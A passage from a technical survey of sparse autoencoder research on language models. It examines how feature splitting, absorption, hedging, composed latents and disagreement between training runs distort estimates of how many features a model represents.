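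Llama Scope's main example of a new feature is a latent in the wider dictionary that fires only on Brexit. The most similar latent in the smaller dictionaries is a general one for historical movements. Llama Scope concludes that wider dictionaries learn entirely new features and don't just combine old ones, but the Brexit latent could also be described as part of the general one that has split off. The example comes from a single hand-picked group, so it shows little about how often wider dictionaries learn new features.

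The training objective can also produce splits when the underlying features have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial case of this in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents gets a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. They found no study that tests whether the split latents reported in GPT-2 small have distinct causal roles.

The general feature may also be real. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting hierarchies, so a general latent may disappear from a wider dictionary even though the network still represents the general concept. When three latents replace one, the correct count could be one, three, or four, depending on whether the network represents only the general feature, only the three specific ones, or all four.

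Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, provide evidence that much of the dictionary growth for one small model was splitting. They decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces called subcomponents, aiming for as few as possible to matter on any input. They ran the method at four capacities, the largest eight times the smallest, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents each time. By contrast, when they widened transcoders for the same model from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of alive latents grew roughly in proportion.

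The difference comes from how the method treats subcomponents that a given input doesn't need. An ordinary dictionary can replace one latent with ten narrow ones and leave nine of them off. Bushnaq and colleagues require the model to keep working when the unneeded subcomponents are switched on or off in any combination. If ten near-copies shared one job, switching several on together would make the output too large, so training discourages them. The researchers also report a geometric check indicating that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

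This shows that a count can level off when the method penalizes splitting, but 7,000 isn't an estimate of the number of features. Subcomponents are parts of the weights, and one might process many features. The count also omits subcomponents that are active less than once per million tokens, which leaves out anything as rare as the concepts that separated the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

### How much of the growth counts as features

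The 43% from the first GPT-2 step is a share of all the latents in the larger dictionary, including those that take the place of old ones. The share of the growth that is new is the number of novel latents divided by the 768 that the doubling added. If the 879 reconstruction latents still cover everything the original 768 did, only 111 of the added latents went into splitting, and the other 657, or 86%, are new. A similar calculation for the Frankenstein collection gives 82% for the whole increase from 768 to 49,152.

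Both figures depend on the cut-off. They are too high if many of the novel latents are pieces of a three-way or larger split, or if the larger dictionary has lost features that the smaller one had. They are too low if many of the reconstruction latents represent real features that the smaller dictionary had merged. A lower cut-off would reduce the novel share and therefore the estimate of growth, but it would also misclassify more latents like the one for "make sure", whose closest match is at 0.35.

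For GPT-2 small, a large part of the growth, possibly most of it, seems to be new information. How much of the growth consists of new features is much less certain. We can't assume the same proportions hold for Claude 3 Sonnet, because Leask and colleagues studied only two small language models, and their widest dictionary was less than a tenth the width of the narrowest one for Claude.

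## How absorption and hedging distort the count

The comparisons in GPT-2 small relied mostly on the directions of latents. But a latent can have the right direction and still fail to fire where it should, or its direction can blend two features. Both errors distort estimates of how many features a model has, especially those based on how often latents fire.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent's direction already includes the general one. In feature hedging, a latent in a narrow dictionary mixes in parts of related features that have no latent of their own. Wider dictionaries tend to have more absorption and less hedging, so an experimenter can't avoid both by choosing the right width.

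### Why training favours absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "short" to explain the problem. Suppose a language model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The "short" feature never occurs without the S feature, so the S feature is the parent and the "short" feature is its child.

Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The activations are $f_1$ for most S-words and $f_1 + f_2$ for "short". The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both fire on "short". But there is a whole family of alternatives, with encoder templates $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

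$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

With $\delta = 0$, this is the obvious dictionary. As $\delta$ rises to 1, the parent latent responds less and less to "short", while the child latent carries more of the parent's direction. On "short", the two latents respond with strengths $1-\delta$ and $1$, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

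The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes these dictionaries. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ the probability of any other S-word, the responses add up on average to

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where "short" activates one latent instead of two. In one of Chanin and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The two latents' firing rates sum to 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. The trained dictionary learned the absorbed version.

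The formula leaves out the length of the decoder directions, and $d_2$ gets longer as it takes on the parent's direction. Templeton and colleagues' penalty multiplies each response by this length, so the penalty for "short" is 2 without absorption and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, with it. The reduction is smaller, but training still favours absorption. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but it limits the number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them for something else. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a variant of TopK.

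Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied a little, the parent latent still fired alongside the child feature, but at about a fifth of its usual strength. If the child sometimes occurred without the parent, the parent latent fired at about two thirds of its usual strength when both were present.

In this example the count is still correct, with two latents for two features, but the frequencies are wrong: the parent latent fires on 20% of inputs, while the parent feature is present in 25%. The error grows as more children get latents. If every S-word in the data had its own latent, the parent latent might never fire, and the experimenter would record a dead latent where the network has a common feature.

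### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real dictionaries by using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

One of the narrower dictionaries has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can identify the word's first letter. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly as the S latent normally would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. Switching it off had little effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from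 its direction, so the "short" latent was carrying the information about the first letter.

They measured how often this happens in four steps:

1. For each letter, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the latent or latents for that letter, allowing for harmless splits such as one latent for "L" and another for "l".
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents fires.
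4. Among the latents that do fire on such a word, find the one with the most effect on the model's answer. Count the word as a case of absorption if that latent is at least slightly aligned with the probe and its effect is clearly larger than any other's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones and some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0, and varied a lot between letters.

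They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. This worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000, as expected if more of the information about the letter is spread across other latents in wider dictionaries.

The measured rates probably understate absorption on this task, because the method misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. But absorption may be unusually common in spelling, because each letter has a huge number of child words, many of them frequent enough to have their own latents. A parent feature with only a few children would have fewer latents that could absorb it.

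### Whether absorption changes the frequency curve

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested a much broader range of latents. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 text snippets that activate the latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that also activate it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million.

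Poorly written snippets don't seem to explain the failures. Human raters judged 79% of the snippets that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from ones that did, compared with 83% of the snippets that had activated it. The decline with width also appeared in seven types of dictionary at smaller scales, and in Gemma Scope it remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. Absorption is one possible cause, though a latent could miss cases for other reasons.

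If latents miss 15% of cases, the estimate of the rank-frequency exponent $s$ changes little. If every latent misses the same share, the slope of the curve doesn't change. To lower the estimate from 1.1 to 1.0 between ranks 100 and 10,000, the common latents would have to lose about 37% of their firings while the rare ones lost none. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between a latent's sensitivity and its frequency, so such a difference is unlikely for the latents they studied.

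That evidence doesn't cover the long tail. The test excluded any latent with fewer than 15 usable examples in 2 million tokens, which ruled out almost all latents that fire on fewer than one token in 130,000. In the million-latent dictionaries, this and another filter removed 79% of the latents. The snippets also resembled text on which a latent fires strongly, so they may have been easier than average.

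### How a narrow dictionary blends features

Hedging occurs when two related features have only one latent between them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with a dictionary that has a single latent. The data again contains a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$ that occurs only with the parent. One might expect the latent to represent only the parent.

Suppose the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from the parent's direction towards the child's. To keep the algebra simple, let the encoder and decoder use the same direction, with no offset. If the parent occurs alone with probability $a$ and with the child with probability $b$, the average reconstruction error is

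$$a \sin^2\theta + b\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

For a small angle, the tilt costs about $a\theta^2$ when the parent is alone and saves about $2b\theta$ when the child is present. If $\theta$ is small enough, the saving is always larger. The error is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, a case that Chanin and colleagues plotted, the best angle is about 17 degrees. The error is then 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that represents only the parent. If the child accompanies the parent three times out of four, the best angle is 40 degrees, and the latent is an almost equal blend of the two. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the latent has to fire on the same inputs whether or not it mixes in the child.

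The formula also agrees well with a trained dictionary. The parent occurred without the child in 20% of inputs and with it in 5%, so $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$. The formula predicts that the child's share of the latent's direction will be 0.24 times the parent's, and the ratio in the trained dictionary was about a quarter.

Hedging can also occur between features that don't form a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent can blend them, although a strong enough sparsity penalty may prevent this. If they occur together less often than chance, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty doesn't help. When the two were independent, the latent represented only the first feature, but the dictionary's constant offset absorbed some of the second.

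### Hedging in language models

To detect hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues tested whether adding latents to a dictionary changed its existing ones. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part. They trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to each, and trained them on another 250 million. They also gave a copy of each original dictionary the same extra training without new latents.

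Their measure, the hedging degree, compares the old latents in the two versions. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two directions of old latent $i$, and $L$ is the number of old latents, then

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{new latents}) \rVert - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, \text{random directions}) \rVert \Big)$$

Here Proj is the part of the difference that lies along the given directions. Subtracting the result for random directions removes the part expected by chance.

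In dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths. It fell as dictionaries widened but was still above zero at 65,536. The narrowest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is 16 times as wide as that, so the experiment doesn't show how much hedging remains in dictionaries with millions of latents.

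In one case, the researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links. Part of the stylesheet feature had therefore already been in the smaller dictionary, mixed into the "rel" latent.

Hedging can therefore make a new feature look like a repeat. Leask and colleagues classed a latent as new if adding it to a smaller dictionary lowered the error. In the earlier one-latent dictionary, with the child present in three of every four cases, the blended latent already supplies about 91% of the child's direction whenever the child occurs. Adding a perfect latent for the child, with nothing else changed, would supply that direction almost twice and raise the error. The test would then class the added latent as a repeat,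 even though the smaller dictionary had no separate latent for the child.

### Trading one error for the other

Hedging can occur only when a feature lacks its own latent, while absorption can occur only when a parent feature and its child both have one. Adding a latent for "short" can therefore remove that feature from a blend but also cause the "starts with S" latent to stop firing on "short". Each additional child feature that gets a latent can cause another such failure in the parent's latent.

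Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then a larger group that includes those latents, and so on up to the whole dictionary. With nested groups of sizes $m$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is not, the parent latent has to fire on "short", because the first group can't rely on the child latent to supply the parent's direction.

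But the first group acts like a very narrow dictionary, so its latents show hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave each group's loss an adjustable weight. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group made the two errors nearly cancel.

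On Gemma 2 2B, they used groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting dictionaries beat ordinary dictionaries and standard Matryoshka ones on three measures of quality, though larger weights on the inner groups did better on another measure. They don't expect one weight per group to work for every feature, because the right balance depends on how often each parent and child occur together. Matryoshka dictionaries were among the seven types whose sensitivity fell with width in Tian and colleagues' tests, so the nested design doesn't stop latents from missing more cases as dictionaries grow.

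### Choosing the wrong L0

A dictionary can blend features if L0 is too low, even if it has a latent for each of them. Suppose it has one latent for each of two features, but only one latent may fire on each input. Tilting each latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the other feature gives the same error formula as in the hedging example, except that $a$ is now the probability that exactly one feature is present and $b$ the probability that both are. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.05$, a tilt of 9 degrees lowers the error by 16% compared with untilted latents.

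L0 also affects how often latents fire. Let precision be the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall the share of true cases on which it fires. If a feature occurs with frequency $p$, its latent fires with frequency

$$p \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiments, latents in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, so their firing frequencies would be too low. In dictionaries with a high L0, latents tended to have low precision and high recall, so their firing frequencies would be too high.

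The L0 that gave the best average balance of precision and recall was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 tested, while those for other letters did best at around 30 to 50. A dictionary could therefore overstate the frequency of some features and understate that of others, which would distort the rank-frequency curve more than an error that affects all features equally.

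### Latents for combinations

In the example with only one active latent, widening the dictionary with a third latent that represents both features together would remove the blending. The dictionary would then reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would have three latents for two features. The third is a composed latent, like the one for blue squares in Leask and colleagues' example.

Composed latents resemble absorption in that one latent encodes what two could encode separately. But "short" is a feature in its own right, whereas a composed latent represents only the joint presence of other features.

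A dictionary may even learn a common combination before a rare feature. Suppose all features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and the penalty accounts for the length of decoder directions. Each time two features occur together, a composed latent reduces the loss by $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda$, or 0.059 if $\lambda = 0.1$. The first latent for a missing feature reduces it by $1-\lambda = 0.9$ each time the feature occurs. Learning a combination that occurs once in 1,000 tokens therefore reduces the average loss as much as learning a new feature that occurs once in about 15,000.

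If 300 features are active on a token, about 45,000 pairs of features are active too, and most pairs will be much rarer than either feature alone. Some latents in a wide dictionary that look like evidence of a long tail may therefore be combinations of common features.

### Tests with a known number of features

Conjecture's artificial data had only 512 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides larger datasets whose features overlap, form hierarchies and tend to occur together. The standard version has 16,384 features.

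The recommended dictionary for this data has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this setup to train 35 dictionaries of five types, with L0 between 15 and 45, and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096 features and miss the rest. For comparison, it includes a perfect dictionary made from the true directions of the first 4,096. Even for that dictionary, counting latents would give a quarter of the true number. The trained dictionaries are likely to do worse, because many of the missing features are correlated with features that have latents, which is when hedging occurs.

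Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that their artificial data reproduces several problems seen in language models. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents, and changing L0 trades precision against recall. Every feature in the data is a simple direction, so these problems don't require features to be curved, ambiguous or otherwise strange. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) recovered rare features better on data from the same benchmark by changing how the dictionary learns.

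In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to predict when a dictionary will merge a whole family of features. Absorption in their sense differs from the "short" example because the child features lose their latents and only the parent has one, as if "apple", "banana" and "pear" all activated a single latent for fruit.

They give each child the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to the family, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. Suppose $k$ children are active at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ but loses everything specific to the children, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

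$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. With only one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. This limits how much the result can explain, since text that mentions an apple often mentions no other fruit. The formula also ignores width, although a narrow dictionary may merge a family because it has too few latents.

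On artificial data, the predicted threshold was within about 5% of the observed transition in all 30 settings. This test mainly checked the algebra, because it compared the losses of the two strategies directly. For trained dictionaries, the prediction was close in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues committed in advance to a test on 50 families of words in the small model Pythia-160m. The test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and a measure of merging, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced much of this result to family size, because in a small family any one latent is more likely to look dominant by chance.

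They then developed a second measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children, and settled its definition before testing it on new families. After controlling for family size, the correlations on the new families were −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. Families with randomly swapped children didn't reproduce these correlations, which is reasonable evidence that dictionaries represent real families differently from arbitrary groups. But with family size controlled, the predicted threshold depends mainly on how distinctive the children are, so the correlations don't confirm the formula itself. The controls also didn't match the families on word frequency, which strongly affects whether a concept gets a latent.

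Absorption, hedging, splitting and composed latents push a count in different directions, so no single factor can correct for all of them. The table gives the usual effect of each.

| Distortion | Number of latents | Measured frequencies | Estimate of the number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Too high if the narrower latents don't match separate features | One common feature looks like several rarer ones | Too high, unless the split separates features that were merged |
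| Absorption | Usually unchanged, but one too few if children replace the parent entirely | Too low for the parent | Slightly too low if parents disappear; estimates from the frequency curve can err either way |
| Hedging | Too low, because some features have no latent of their own | Unchanged for a parent blended with its child; too high if the latent also fires on a second feature alone | Too low, and features that later get a latent may look like repeats |
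| Composed latents | Too high, because combinations get latents too | Too low for the simple features; the combinations add rare latents | Too high, with a tail that looks longer than it is |

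## Whether repeated training runs find the same features

The artificial datasets came with a list of true features to check a dictionary against. A real language model has no such list, but one can train the same dictionary on it twice, changing only the random starting weights, and compare the results. If dictionaries learned the most common features on one fixed list, the two runs should mostly agree. In the best-known comparison, only 30% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in the other.

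### Matching latents across runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one dictionary might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

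The comparison pairs latents across training runs twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder templates. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7. Random directions are almost never that similar in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160m, trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

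The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 latents per run and 103,000 in total, more than three times the width of a single dictionary. If each were a real feature that the other runs had missed, the layer would have far more features than any one of these dictionaries could hold, and the overlap between runs could in principle be used to estimate the total. But the runs might also be dividing the same features differently, or some latents might not represent anything.

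Some unmatched latents have a clear meaning. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly well where the latent fires. Its assigned counterpart in the other run has a similarity to it of about 0.10 and responds to fragments inside longer words.

### How agreement depends on training

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent $i$ in one dictionary, they calculated how often it reappeared:

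$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a latent at similarity 0.7 or more}}{95}$$

On average, two runs shared about 75% of their latents. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the language model and layer were different, and a match required only similar decoder directions. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

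How well runs agree depends a lot on the type of dictionary. Both groups found that ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty agree better than TopK ones. In GPT-2, with just over 60 latents active per token, 81% of the ReLU latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. However, the ReLU dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Earlier work on GPT-2 also used ReLU dictionaries and reported good agreement. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found its training robust to two seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the text samples.

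Allowing more latents to fire on each token makes TopK dictionaries agree less across training runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m at each of three settings for the number of active latents per token. With 64 active latents, 64% of the latents had a match in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active latents and to 3% with 256. Most latents at the 256 setting were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% matched.

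*Position*, the 2025 paper that urges researchers to prioritize consistent features, is more optimistic about what suitable training can achieve. Some of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from using different measures. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries with 64 active latents, the average similarity between a latent and its best match was 0.79, but 36% of the latents lacked a match in at least one of the other two runs.

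The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries for Pythia-160m agreed less, and concluded that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at one GPT-2 layer but rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160m. None of these studies compared dictionaries with millions of latents, so we don't know how well two dictionaries the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet would agree.

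### Whether more data makes runs agree

Too little training data could explain some of the disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of dictionary on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens or fewer, reconstruction was often close to that of the 500-million-token version, but the latents needed much more data to stabilize. The table gives the share of latents that matched the 500-million-token version for Gemma 2 2B, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens.

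| Training tokens | ReLU dictionary | BatchTopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

These percentages may be higher than two independent runs would give. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

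More data doesn't seem to remove the disagreement completely. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data for their GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues think each dictionary training run finds the same region of activation space (a subspace) but ends up with different directions within it. Similarly, two perpendicular arrows can describe every point on a sheet of paper, and so can the same pair turned by any angle.

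One experiment used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the runs found similar subspaces.

Counting distinct directions would give the wrong number of features here. A plane can hold at most seven directions if every pair must have a similarity below 0.7, so the 20 features could never count as more than seven. In a subspace with many dimensions, the count could instead be too high, because an enormous number of distinct directions can fit and each new run could add some without finding any new features.

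The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively occupied 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The subspace from one run closely approximated those from other runs, but some overlap is unavoidable because any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 132 dimensions. Stronger evidence comes from a simple classifier that was trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one run and worked almost as well on another. Unstable latents therefore seem to come from a recognizable part of activation space, which one wouldn't expect if they were pure noise.

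Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary were more likely to reappear across runs than isolated ones. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded parts to be the least reproducible, since a run could choose among many similar directions there.

The matches in crowded regions also proved genuine. Matched latents generally fired on the same tokens, and their responses had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation. For feature splitting, this suggests that groups of closely related latents can be quite reproducible, whether or not the latents correspond to separate features.

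### Whether the rare latents are the unstable ones

Rare latents are less stable on average, but firing frequency explains only a small part of the difference in stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents tended to have no match in any other run, but many latents that fired often had no match either.

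Lim and colleagues tested how well a latent's frequency predicts its stability. In a pair of Pythia-70m latents where only one is stable, the more frequent latent is the stable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The more crowded latent is the stable one 82% of the time. In GPT-2 small, frequency predicted stability no better than chance.

These results provide little evidence about the long tail. Lim and colleagues excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000. Even the unstable latents in GPT-2 fired about once in 560 tokens on average. A concept that appears once in 12 million tokens, roughly the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, is more than 20,000 times rarer than those unstable latents.

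The unstable latents in GPT-2 don't look much like the rare concepts in the dark matter argument, such as coffee shops and streets, either. Their automatically generated descriptions mentioned a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. A typical unstable latent responds to words starting with "Tor". Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable ones' lower frequency, still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. At least in this dictionary, the training runs seem to differ largely in how they divide up spelling patterns, with little sign of undiscovered rare concepts.

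### Solving for the active latents one input at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all the responses in one quick pass, which often gives a worse answer than searching for the best responses to each input. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that these errors make runs diverge, since the dictionary learns from the responses. Their method removes the encoder. For each activation vector $x$, it solves

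$$\min_{a \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_j a_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the response of latent $j$. It then recalculates the sizes of the nonzero responses without the penalty, and updates the directions $d_j$. An extra term discourages latents that fire together from having similar directions.

Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial data with between 3,072 and 12,288 features, whose frequencies ranged from all equal to a power law with $s = 1$. Ordinary dictionaries recovered the features less well as the number of features grew and the tail got longer. The new method recovered them almost perfectly in all 16 settings. So a long tail doesn't have to make runs find different features, at least when the features are simple directions and the dictionary has the right width.

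The improvement was smaller on two language models and two image models. The average similarity between matched latents was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six other types of dictionary but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may have more concepts, more unequal frequencies, or features that aren't single directions. They tested only small models and dictionaries of up to 12,288 latents.

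The new method improved agreement between runs, but it also raised the count. On the image model CLIP, it found about 9,000 reproducible latents, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU dictionary of the same width, and the number was still rising as the dictionary widened. Many of the additional latents are more specific. Where the ReLU dictionary had one latent for beer bottles, the new one had five similar latents, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. These may be real features that the ReLU dictionary merged, or consistent pieces of one feature, so agreement between runs isn't enough to make a count meaningful.

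### Latents that may match no feature

Interpretability is a poor test of whether a latent represents something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries trained on untrained transformers with random weights could still produce latents with plausible automatic explanations. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this with a random version of GPT-2. The explanations again often scored well, but the share of latents that were stable across runs fell sharply, so comparing runs revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

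In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the dictionary. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder templates in another. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. They report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these baselines, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using latents to edit the model's behaviour.

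This shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a latent's direction matches a feature. It doesn't show that ordinary latents are random, since the rest of the dictionary still learned from real activations. Comparing runs would distinguish dictionaries with fixed random directions from reproducible ones, because two dictionaries with different random directions would almost never match at a similarity of 0.7.

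Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries with 3,200 latents on artificial data with 3,200 features. The features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Counting the latents would have given the right number of features, even though most of the features had no matching latent.

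Latents can also be reproducible and still inflate a count. In Nanda's replication, nearly all the latents in the ultralow density cluster detected one direction. If a second run produced a similar cluster, comparing encoder templates would match thousands of latents in one run with thousands in the other, even under one-to-one pairing, though together they would represent at most one feature. Choi and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem on CLIP. Without the term that discourages similar directions, agreement between runs rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but about 5,600 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates.

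## Whether reconstruction error consists of missing rare features

A dictionary leaves part of each activation vector unexplained, whichever latents its training run finds. One natural explanation is that this reconstruction error consists of features that have no latent yet. If so, the size of the error could indicate how much of the long tail is missing, even if the missing features haven't been found.

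If reconstruction error consists of missing rare features, each new latent should remove one missing feature's share of the error, as in the simplest version of Michaud and colleagues' allocation model. The error should therefore fall steadily towards zero as the dictionary widens. It should also occur only on tokens where rare concepts come up.

The second prediction has some support. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data often have larger reconstruction errors than familiar ones. The first prediction fits the evidence less well, because the loss curves that Gao and colleagues fitted level off above zero.

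### Predicting the error from the activations

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error itself. (By "dark matter" they mean everything a dictionary fails to reconstruct, whereas Olah meant rare features.) They studied the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using about 150,000 activation vectors, they fitted one linear formula for the size of the error and another for the whole error vector:

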